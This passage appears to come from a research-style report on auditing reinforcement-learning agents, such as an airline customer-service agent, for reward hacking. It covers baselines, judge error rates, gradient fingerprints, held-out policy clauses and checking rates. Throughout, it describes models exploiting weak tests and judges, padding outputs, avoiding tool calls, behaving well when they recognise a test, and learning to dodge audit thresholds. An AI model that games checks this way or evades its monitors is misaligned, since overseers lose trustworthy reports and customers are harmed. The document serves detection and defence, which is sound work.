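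Zhang's experiment also shows why an audit needs a baseline. Answers that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of the rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's accepted wrong answers as among the trained model's. Someone who tested only the finished model would not have seen this and might have concluded that it had learned to exploit the weak tests.

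Zhang also trained a comparison model on the extra tests alone, and it ended only 0.2 percentage points ahead on new problems. Training two other models for 800 steps, twice as long, produced no clear growth either, although for one of them the experiment would probably have missed a rise of about four points. These were small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a wrong program received no more reward than a right one. One would expect this result when violations are not penalized but bring no extra reward.

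To separate exploitation from old habits, the airline would score its agent before training, at several checkpoints and at the end, each time with the same simulated customers, list of clauses, judge, prompt and threshold. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), judges score runs from 0 to 10. Because judges use different parts of that scale, the researchers set a separate threshold for each judge and environment, aiming to flag 5% of clean runs. Changing the judge or its threshold between checkpoints could therefore create an apparent rise in exploitation or hide a real one.

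An imperfect instrument can still measure a change if its errors stay constant. Let v be the true share of runs with a violation, s the share of those that the judge flags, and f the share of clean runs that it flags by mistake. The share of all runs that it flags is

s·v + f·(1 − v)

With s = 0.6 and f = 0.05, a rise in violations from 10% to 30% appears as a rise from 10.5% to 21.5%. The measured rise is too small but in the right direction. If training also makes the agent's offers subtler, so that s falls to 0.2, the final figure is 9.5% and the agent seems to have improved slightly. People should therefore label a small sample of runs at each checkpoint to check whether the judge's error rates have changed.

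The share of accepted runs that contain violations can also mislead. In one of Zhang's longer experiments, genuinely wrong programs became a smaller share of the rewarded ones, mostly because the model was writing more correct programs. An airline should therefore report violations as a share of all runs as well as of accepted runs. A rise in both shares, without a similar rise in an agent whose checker covers the clause, would be good evidence of exploitation.

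### Signs in behaviour

Some signs of exploitation are easy to count. A chart of calls per run would have shown that the agent had stopped making write calls on the airline tasks. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, a count of cited features would have shown the padding under the sufficiency checker within the first third of training.

These counts come from the training record, and someone has to interpret them to judge correctness. To tell avoidance from better compliance, the airline has to know how many tasks required a change. It also has to choose what to count, and Arunkumar and colleagues chose well because they had predicted the padding.

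Many accepted violations leave no such sign. Zhang searched the accepted wrong programs for known cheating tricks and found none. For the most persistent error, the 55 wrong answers were all different programs, and each looked like an honest attempt.

### The same call, permitted and forbidden

A matched pair is two situations that differ in one fact, which makes a call permitted in one and forbidden in the other. Shen's work-order tasks, which came in two versions with different request limits, were matched pairs. The method also works for speech. In one conversation, a customer whose flight was cancelled asks for compensation, and in the other the customer only mentions the cancellation. An agent that offers a voucher in both is ignoring the condition, and one that offers it in neither has learned to avoid vouchers. Running the pairs before training as well shows whether the agent already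 behaved this way.

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts to identify exploits in mathematics. They disguised the correct answer to each problem as an ID number in the prompt and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these problems. Then they replaced the number with a wrong answer. If the model solved a problem with the correct number but failed with the wrong one, they counted its original answer as an exploit. The trained model scored 67.9% with the leaked answers, but only 5.7% of its answers remained correct after the number was changed. A model trained on the same problems without leaks scored 48.4%.

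Pairs thus catch exploits even when the transcript looks innocent. Their coverage is limited because someone must think of each clause and construct situations in which it matters. They could also miss exploits by an agent that recognises the test and behaves well during it.

### The agent's reasoning and its gradients

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of an exploit. Wang and colleagues compared this method with two others on coding problems with leaked answers and on multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can guess. They measured each method by its F1 score, which is high only if the method finds most of the exploits and raises few false alarms.

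| Method | Logic questions | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the reasoning | About 40% | About 10% |
| Cut the reasoning short and test whether the model already has the answer | About 60% | About 60% |
| Gradient fingerprints | About 80% | About 80% |

The readers were open Qwen2.5 models with 72 and 32 billion parameters. On the mathematics problems, the reader began to find exploits reliably only once they were obvious in the text. Current models might do better, but no reader can find an exploit that the reasoning doesn't mention. An airline agent that has learned to offer vouchers early may do so without writing anything about customers who hang up.

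Gradient fingerprints use the model's internal calculations instead of its words. Wang and colleagues compute and use them in five steps:

1. Choose the five layers of the model in which its internal representation of the response changes most.
2. Attach a small set of extra parameters to each layer, and calculate the direction in which these parameters would have to move to make the response more probable. This direction is the gradient.
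3. Compress the gradient into a shorter list of numbers by random projection and scale it to a standard length. The result is the fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints of all responses into two clusters.
5. Have a reviewer read the 16 responses closest to the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the exploits.

A new response gets a score based on its squared distances to the two centres, d_E for the exploit cluster and d_H for the honest one:

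S = exp(−d_E) / (exp(−d_E) + exp(−d_H))

For example, distances of 0.5 and 1.5 give a score of 0.73, which suggests an exploit.

Moya and colleagues' training record already includes gradients, so clustering them cannot by itself reveal which cluster is wrong. The reviewer learns that by reading 32 responses. In the experiments, a strong language model replaced the human expert.

On the mathematics problems, the fingerprints detected exploits from the earliest checkpoints, before exploits were common. They became less accurate when more than 90% of the responses were exploits, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size. Wang and colleagues also used the scores to choose honest answers for further training. This raised the share of mathematics problems that the model truly solved from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% after training on randomly chosen correct answers.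 On code problems, the share rose from 19.6% to 23.3% when the fingerprints were used to choose answers, but fell to 15.9% when answers were chosen randomly.

Wang and colleagues did not test agents that use tools or talk to customers. In long conversations, the two main clusters might separate cancellations from new bookings, with violations in both. Violations that occur in a few percent of runs might not form a cluster. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

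### Could a strong judge read every run?

A company may not need any of this if a strong language model can read every run alongside the full policy and is rarely wrong. Such a judge has the outside knowledge that the propositions call for, and Sharma and colleagues' AgentPex already works roughly this way.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested judges on 2,160 runs of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. When given the same run twice, the main judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the final-state check on only 56.2% of runs. Human annotators confirmed 11 runs in which the agent had made a write call that the policy forbade. The main judge passed at least 10 of these runs, whether or not it was given the policy. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct runs.

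A simple program also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task required a write call with whether one occurred. But it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a write call was required, and a company has no answer key for its real customers.

Other studies found both missed violations and false alarms. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge reviewed 207 cases for compliance and reported violations in 77% of them, while people found violations in 20%. The judge missed only 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three recent models (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) reviewed 30 runs from the agent benchmark ClawsBench and found one of the five violations that people identified. Five violations are too few for a reliable rate, but the result gives little reason to assume that the newest models avoid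 these errors.

Judges do better on narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested judges on the logs of coding agents and reports that they agreed strongly with people on matters such as file reading. Agreement was weaker on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. For the airline, this favours asking the judge about one clause at a time.

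How a company uses the verdicts also matters. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 defects, and the automatic quality gate reported none. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirmations or the shopping cart, and the judge had filed 113 under "brand voice" because its form had no category for such problems. The gate didn't use the judge's scores anyway. Adding the missing categories and connecting the scores to the gate could fix much of this failure.

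Giving the judge more evidence should also help. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model tried to identify exploits in 40 runs using only the transcript and the result, without the records of what happened on the host computer and how the reward arose. It was right only 36.4% of the time. According to *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.2 detected 45% of exploits when it saw each run alone and 63% when it could compare several runs. Group-relative training already produces several runs of each task, so a company could easily show its judge the whole group.

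Judges may have more trouble with stronger agents. Zhang asked judges to tell wrong programs from right ones among answers that had passed the original tests, and measured the probability that a judge ranked a wrong program as more suspect than a right one. Guessing would give 0.5. On answers from the small trained models, GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.9, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.62 on its own answers. Another model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did no better on those answers, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's leniency towards its own work probably doesn't explain the low score. More likely, a stronger model's mistakes are harder to see, although Zhang tested only two such models on one set of problems.

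A judge is therefore most useful as a measuring tool whose error rates the company has checked on hand-labelled runs, including runs by the trained agent. If the company also added the judge's verdicts to the reward, the judge would become part of the checker, and training could favour whatever violations it misses, as happened with the Gaia2 agent that filled its messages with code. The company would then need a separate source of information to find those violations.

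## Auditing an agent on policy clauses withheld from training

A held-out policy audit scores a trained agent on clauses or checkers that had no part in its training. A company can prepare for one by leaving some clauses or checkers out of the reward before training starts. The audit can show whether the agent acted correctly, which training logs can't, but what it can find depends on what the company withheld.

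### Tasks, checkers and clauses

| Withheld from training | What the audit can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, scored by the training checker | Habits that work only on practised tasks | Every gap in the checker |
| A second checker for the same clauses | Rules that test for less than their clause requires | Clauses that neither checker encodes |
| Clauses, scored by their own checks | Neglect or exploitation of requirements outside the reward | Clauses unlike the withheld ones |

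Developers routinely test agents on new tasks, but these tests don't reveal gaps in the training checker if the same checker scores them. An agent that has learned to volunteer compensation will do so on new tasks too, and the checker will pass those runs as it did in training.

A second checker can catch faulty rules, such as the one in the simulated bank that accepted any payee in the account's history. It can't help with a clause that nobody encoded. For that, the airline has to write a check for a clause, keep it out of the reward and leave the clause itself in the agent's prompt. The withheld clause then stands in for the ones that the airline overlooked, because the agent can read it but loses no reward for breaking it. (Removing the clause from the prompt as well would test whether the agent follows an unfamiliar rule, as the carry-over experiments did.)

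Pyatkin and colleagues ran a similar test on writing tasks. They gave models types of constraint that had not been in common use and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar ones. Testing with only the familiar constraints would not have revealed this.

### Running the audit

1. List every clause for which someone can write a check, and sort the clauses by type, such as look-ups before a write call, limits on an action, and rules about what the agent says.
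2. Draw the withheld clauses at random within each type.
3. Have people who did not write the training checker write the checks for the withheld clauses, working from the policy text.
4. Keep these checks out of the reward, out of any gate that runs during training, and out of decisions about settings and checkpoints.
5. Score the agent before and after training on the same tasks, with the same simulated customer and the same checks.
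6. Compare the change on the withheld clauses with the change on the trained ones.

Random choice matters because a company that picks the withheld clauses by hand will tend to pick unimportant or easy ones. Sorting the clauses by type first ensures that the draw includes some rules about speech, where real checkers often have gaps. Separate authors are less likely to repeat a misreading like that of the basic economy rule, which was wrong in both the compiled and the hand-written set.

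If the airline can train two agents, it can split the clauses between them, so that each clause is included in one agent's reward and withheld from the other's. It can then compare the two agents' violation rates on every clause. The rates below are invented.

| Clause | Before training | After, clause withheld | After, clause in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 10% | 18% | 3% |
| Announcement | 12% | 11% | 2% |
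| Confirmation | 20% | 12% | 4% |

The agents exploit the gap on compensation, where violations rise only when the reward omits the clause. On announcements, training without the clause changes the violation rate very little. On confirmation, training on the other clauses carries over and reduces violations, though less than training on the clause itself. Subtracting the change in violations when a clause is trained from the change when it is withheld gives +15, +9 and +8 points for the three clauses, respectively. These positive differences show that including a clause in the reward helps, but only the change when the clause is withheld distinguishes exploitation from carry-over, so the airline should report both that change and the difference.

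With a single agent, the airline can compare the average change on withheld and trained clauses, relying on the random draw to make the two sets similar. It should count violations only among runs where the clause applies, and record how often the agent used each tool. Otherwise, an agent that avoids using a tool would appear to comply with the clauses that govern it.

### How many runs

Suppose the airline finds no violation of a withheld clause in 300 independent runs. If the true violation rate were p, the probability of finding none would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The airline can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If its check catches only 60% of violations, the bound rises to about 1.7%.

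Detecting a change takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed at each stage is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Rate before | Rate after | Runs needed at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

Comparing the withheld clause with a trained one adds noise. If violations of the trained clause stay at 5% and occur independently of violations of the withheld clause, the airline needs about 730 runs at each stage to detect the same rise from 5% to 10%.

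These figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one task are not independent. To account for this on AgentDojo, Yu calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole user tasks, each with all its planted instructions. On the 230 test cases that every model completed without error, the model trained on gate-chosen violations had a violation rate 26.5 points lower than the control trained on clean failures, with a confidence interval of 11.0 to 44.9 points. Treating the 230 runs as independent would have given an interval of roughly 20 to 33 points, which is far too narrow because the runs came from only 23 user tasks. An airline therefore gains more from writing new tasks than from repeating old ones.

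Testing only a few clauses also limits what the audit can show. If the airline withholds ten clauses, drawn at random from a long policy, and the agent exploits none of them, up to 26% of the policy's clauses could still be exploitable (at 95% confidence). More runs on the same ten clauses would not lower this figure. Testing many clauses, however, produces false alarms. If the airline tests 20 clauses at a 5% significance level, it should expect about one to show a change by chance, so it should choose its main comparison in advance and retest any single clause that stands out.

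A company could practice this audit on policies whose correct decisions are known. Arunkumar and colleagues released 14 public access-control policies as programs with exact scorers, covering 5,256 situations.

### What separate scorers have caught

The best evidence that separate scoring works comes from models that answer medical and scientific questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model judged each criterion, and the weighted result was the reward. Some training runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers on the same criteria, but its scores were not used in training.

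Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

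Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors, support the panel's verdict. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. The company would not have seen this decline in the training reward, which gave no reason to stop.

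The judge wrongly credited criteria in three ways. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge assumed something that the answer never stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related but different point. A judge could make the same errors with operator policies. For example, if a clause requires the agent to list the details of a change and obtain an explicit yes, a lenient judge might accept a yes without the list.

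A panel of judges cannot find criteria missing from a rubric if it grades with that same rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues also showed. They had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge against answers from the original model. The panel chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's in completeness, but 0.85 lower in factual correctness and 2.91 lower in conciseness.

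The rubrics may explain why. In a sample of about 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, and 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second kind. The evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. But the compensation and announcement clauses are both prohibitions, which are harder to list in full than requirements.

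Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, propose scoring every run twice. At each checkpoint, a developer would take the runs that the training verifier had passed, give them to a panel that played no part in training, and report the share that the panel rejects. The developer would also compare the improvement under the two scorers from the first checkpoint to the last:

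transferred gain = (panel's gain) / (training verifier's gain)

If the training score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and the panel's score from 0.48 to 0.57, the ratio is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3, so less than a third of the apparent improvement shows up in the panel's score. A negative ratio means the agent got worse by the panel's standard. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both gains alongside the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when the training gain is small. They found no one who had run this test on a robot.

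*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) calculated nearly the same quantity for text. It trained language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against small reward models, which are trained to predict how good an answer is. It then measured true quality with two larger reward models that were not used to train the language models. Between 34% and 59% of the gain on the small reward models also appeared in the larger reward models' scores, depending on the pairing of language model and small reward model.

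### Checking often enough to deter

Auditing an agent on withheld clauses measures exploitation but doesn't prevent it. An audit can deter violations during training only if its verdict affects the reward, and the clauses it tests are then no longer withheld. A company therefore needs separate clauses for measuring exploitation and for deterring it.

In the earlier example, an offer of compensation that adds 0.2 to the average reward lowers the agent's reward overall once the average penalty, qλ, exceeds 0.2. Here q is the share of training runs that the airline checks, so at λ = 0.5 it must check more than 40% of them. On this calculation, rare checks with heavy penalties should deter the agent as effectively as frequent checks with light ones.

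Wang and colleagues tested this by varying how often they checked answers while holding the expected fine constant. They checked 2%, 5% or 20% of answers, with fines of 50, 20 or 5 per unit of excess reward. Judges then compared the trained model's answers with those from before reinforcement learning. The trained model won 66.6% of comparisons when trained without checks, 67.2% with 2% of answers checked and 71.4% with 20% checked. Rare, heavy fines therefore barely raised the win rate. This may be partly because a few fined answers dominated the updates. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with the rarest checks and −7.5 with the most frequent.

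In group-relative training, dividing by the standard deviation prevents such extremes, but it also weakens large penalties. In a group of four, no advantage can fall below −1.5, no matter how large the penalty is. As the penalty grows, the advantages of the other three runs approach +0.5, even if some of those runs contain violations that nobody checked.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied which runs to check. They used programming problems and the arithmetic puzzle with an alterable test. Their starting models already cheated in about a quarter of attempts. On the programming problems, they could check about a third of the answers that passed the weak test.

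| Which passing answers they checked | Cheating in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Individual answers chosen at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups chosen at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, starting with those where the fewest answers passed | Near zero |

The condition on qλ helps explain why random checks failed. On a scale where failing scores 0 and passing scores 1, Li and colleagues subtracted 2 from every answer they caught. Checking a third of the passing answers gives qλ = 0.66, but a model that would otherwise fail gains 1 by cheating, so cheating still raised its expected score. They raised qλ to 2 in the groups with few passes by checking every passing answer there. An unchecked violation is also reinforced most strongly in those groups.

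Suppose only one of four runs succeeds, and it contains a violation. Its advantage is +0.75. A penalty of 0.5 reduces this to +0.375, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. A penalty of 1 makes all four rewards equal, so the agent learns nothing from the group. A penalty of 2 makes the advantage −0.75. When Li and colleagues gave caught answers the same reward as failures, cheating persisted at 46%, even though they checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at every step.

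For the airline, this suggests checking the tasks that the agent rarely completes, such as those with the most insistent customers. But the airline can reduce checking only so far. When Li and colleagues could check only a tenth of passing answers, cheating stayed above 40%. At that rate, a much larger penalty suppressed cheating for about 15 steps before it returned.

Predictable rules also carry the risk that an agent may learn to avoid triggering checks. Wang and colleagues also checked answers whenever two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. This rule did well overall, with a win rate of 73.1%, but slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold. The excess was 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random checks, though the difference could be due to chance.

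A company may also be tempted to check less once penalties are high. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this using inspection games, in which an inspector decides whether to pay for a check and another player decides whether to break a rule. Suppose a check costs 1 and catching a violation is worth 10 to the inspector. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 10% of cases contain a violation, so the violation rate settles at 10% whatever the penalty, and a higher penalty only leads the inspector to check less. The airline can avoid this by fixing its checking rate in advance and keeping to it even when it finds few violations.

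### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues use audits differently, in a method they call projected audit correction. Ordinary training moves the model's parameters in the direction g that increases accepted runs fastest. Auditing accepted runs shows which ones break the policy, and this is used to estimate the direction v that would increase violations fastest. The method removes the part of v that lies along g and moves the parameters against the remainder, w. Because w is at right angles to g, this step doesn't change how fast accepted runs are increasing at that moment. Every accepted run is either correct or a violation, so reducing violations increases correct runs by the same amount.

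Suppose the model has two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and v = (0.3, 0.4). Ordinary training then increases violations at a rate of 0.3 and correct runs at a rate of 0.7. The remainder w is (0, 0.4). A correction of strength μ lowers the rate for violations by 0.4²μ = 0.16μ and raises the rate for correct runs by the same amount. Violations start to fall once μ exceeds about 1.9.

Theorem 5.1 gives the general condition. Violations fall and correct runs increase whenever

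μ‖w‖² > v · g

The theorem also limits the share h of accepted runs that contain violations after a training time t:

h(t) ≤ e^(−μκt) h(0) + (D / 4μκ)(1 − e^(−μκt))

D is an upper limit on how strongly ordinary training pushes towards violations, and κ is a lower limit on how effective the correction is. With h(0) = 30%, μκ = 2 and D = 0.4, the share is at most 8.4% at t = 1, and this upper limit approaches 5% as training continues. A stronger correction lowers the upper limit, but constant pressure towards violations keeps it above zero.

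The theorem assumes that the audits cover every violation the agent might commit and that the correction stays effective throughout. Partial audits can suffice if the violations they find resemble the ones they miss. A company can also audit accepted runs at random with probability q and weight each violation it finds by 1/q, so that the estimate of v is right on average. This works only if every accepted run has some chance of being audited. If the airline never audited conversations in Spanish, the guarantee would not cover violations in them.

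In the digit-replacement experiment, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them, and it cut the average number of audits per training run from 293 to 72. The projection step mattered less than the theory might suggest. Under full audits, final accuracy was 97.2% with projection and 98.4% without it. Projection mainly helped early, with accuracy after five rounds at 85.0%, compared with 65.6% without it.

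Random audits of a quarter of accepted answers worked here, although random checks of a third failed for Li and colleagues. The weighting probably accounts for much of the difference, since dividing by q makes up for the answers that nobody checked. Li and colleagues tried similar weighting on the arithmetic puzzle, and it reduced cheating to below 1% when they left out the division by the standard deviation. But accuracy on new puzzles was 6 to 12 points lower than when they concentrated the checks on groups with few passes. Weighted audits give noisy updates, and the noise can make the agent less capable.

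### Costs and blind spots

Withholding clauses may make the agent worse because it gets no practice at them, though the loss may be modest. Peng and colleagues trained models on five types of writing constraint, and the models also improved on most other types, though less than on the ones they had practised. The airline can still enforce a withheld clause with a gate once the agent is serving customers, since the audit only requires the clause to be absent from training. It could choose never to withhold identity checks and other critical clauses, but then the audit would not test them. It could also run the audit on a trial agent and train the final one on every clause, but the audit would then evaluate the training method, not the agent that serves customers.

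The airline can also overstate compliance by using the test results to choose an agent, even if no withheld check entered the reward. Suppose it trains ten agents, all of which break a withheld clause in 5% of runs, and tests each on 300 runs. The best of the ten will typically break the clause in about 3% of its test runs by luck, so reporting that agent's score would overstate its compliance. Repeatedly adjusting the training and retesting has the same effect. The airline therefore needs to reserve some clauses for a single final test, and once it has used a clause to guide training, it should move that clause to the trained set. If the policy is short, the airline can run out of unused clauses quickly.

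Some clauses can't be scored by a program. Pyatkin and colleagues note that many constraints that matter to users have no easily checked answer, and that restricting a test to checkable ones can make it artificial. An audit of an airline agent that used only the tool log would miss most rules about what the agent says. Language models can judge some of these rules, and people can judge the rest. At five minutes per conversation, a person would need about 72 hours to read 430 conversations from before training and 430 from after.

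Finally, the auditors may share the checker's blind spots. In the rubric experiments, the weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made nearly the same mix of errors. Mahmoud and colleagues accept that their panel may share some of these weaknesses. Choosing judges from another developer may not help much. Wang and colleagues found that reward models slightly favoured answers from their own model family, but training against a reward model from the same family did not noticeably increase exploitation. Training the reward models on more data reduced exploitation far more. None of their small reward models could verify facts, and models trained against one of them invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies on at least 97% of test questions.

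Separate checks may also add little when cheating is blatant. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting coding agents that hard-coded expected answers or edited test files. A language model judge was very effective in clear cases, and withheld unit tests improved detection only slightly. Violations are harder to spot in a polite and successful customer conversation, so a check written for one specific clause helps more there.

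The airline can estimate what share of violations its auditors miss, at least for the kinds it can think of, by planting some. If it inserts 20 conversations with known violations among the runs and the auditors find 12, they are catching roughly 60% of such cases, and the airline can adjust its estimates accordingly. People who know the business but didn't help write either set of checks should choose the violations to plant.
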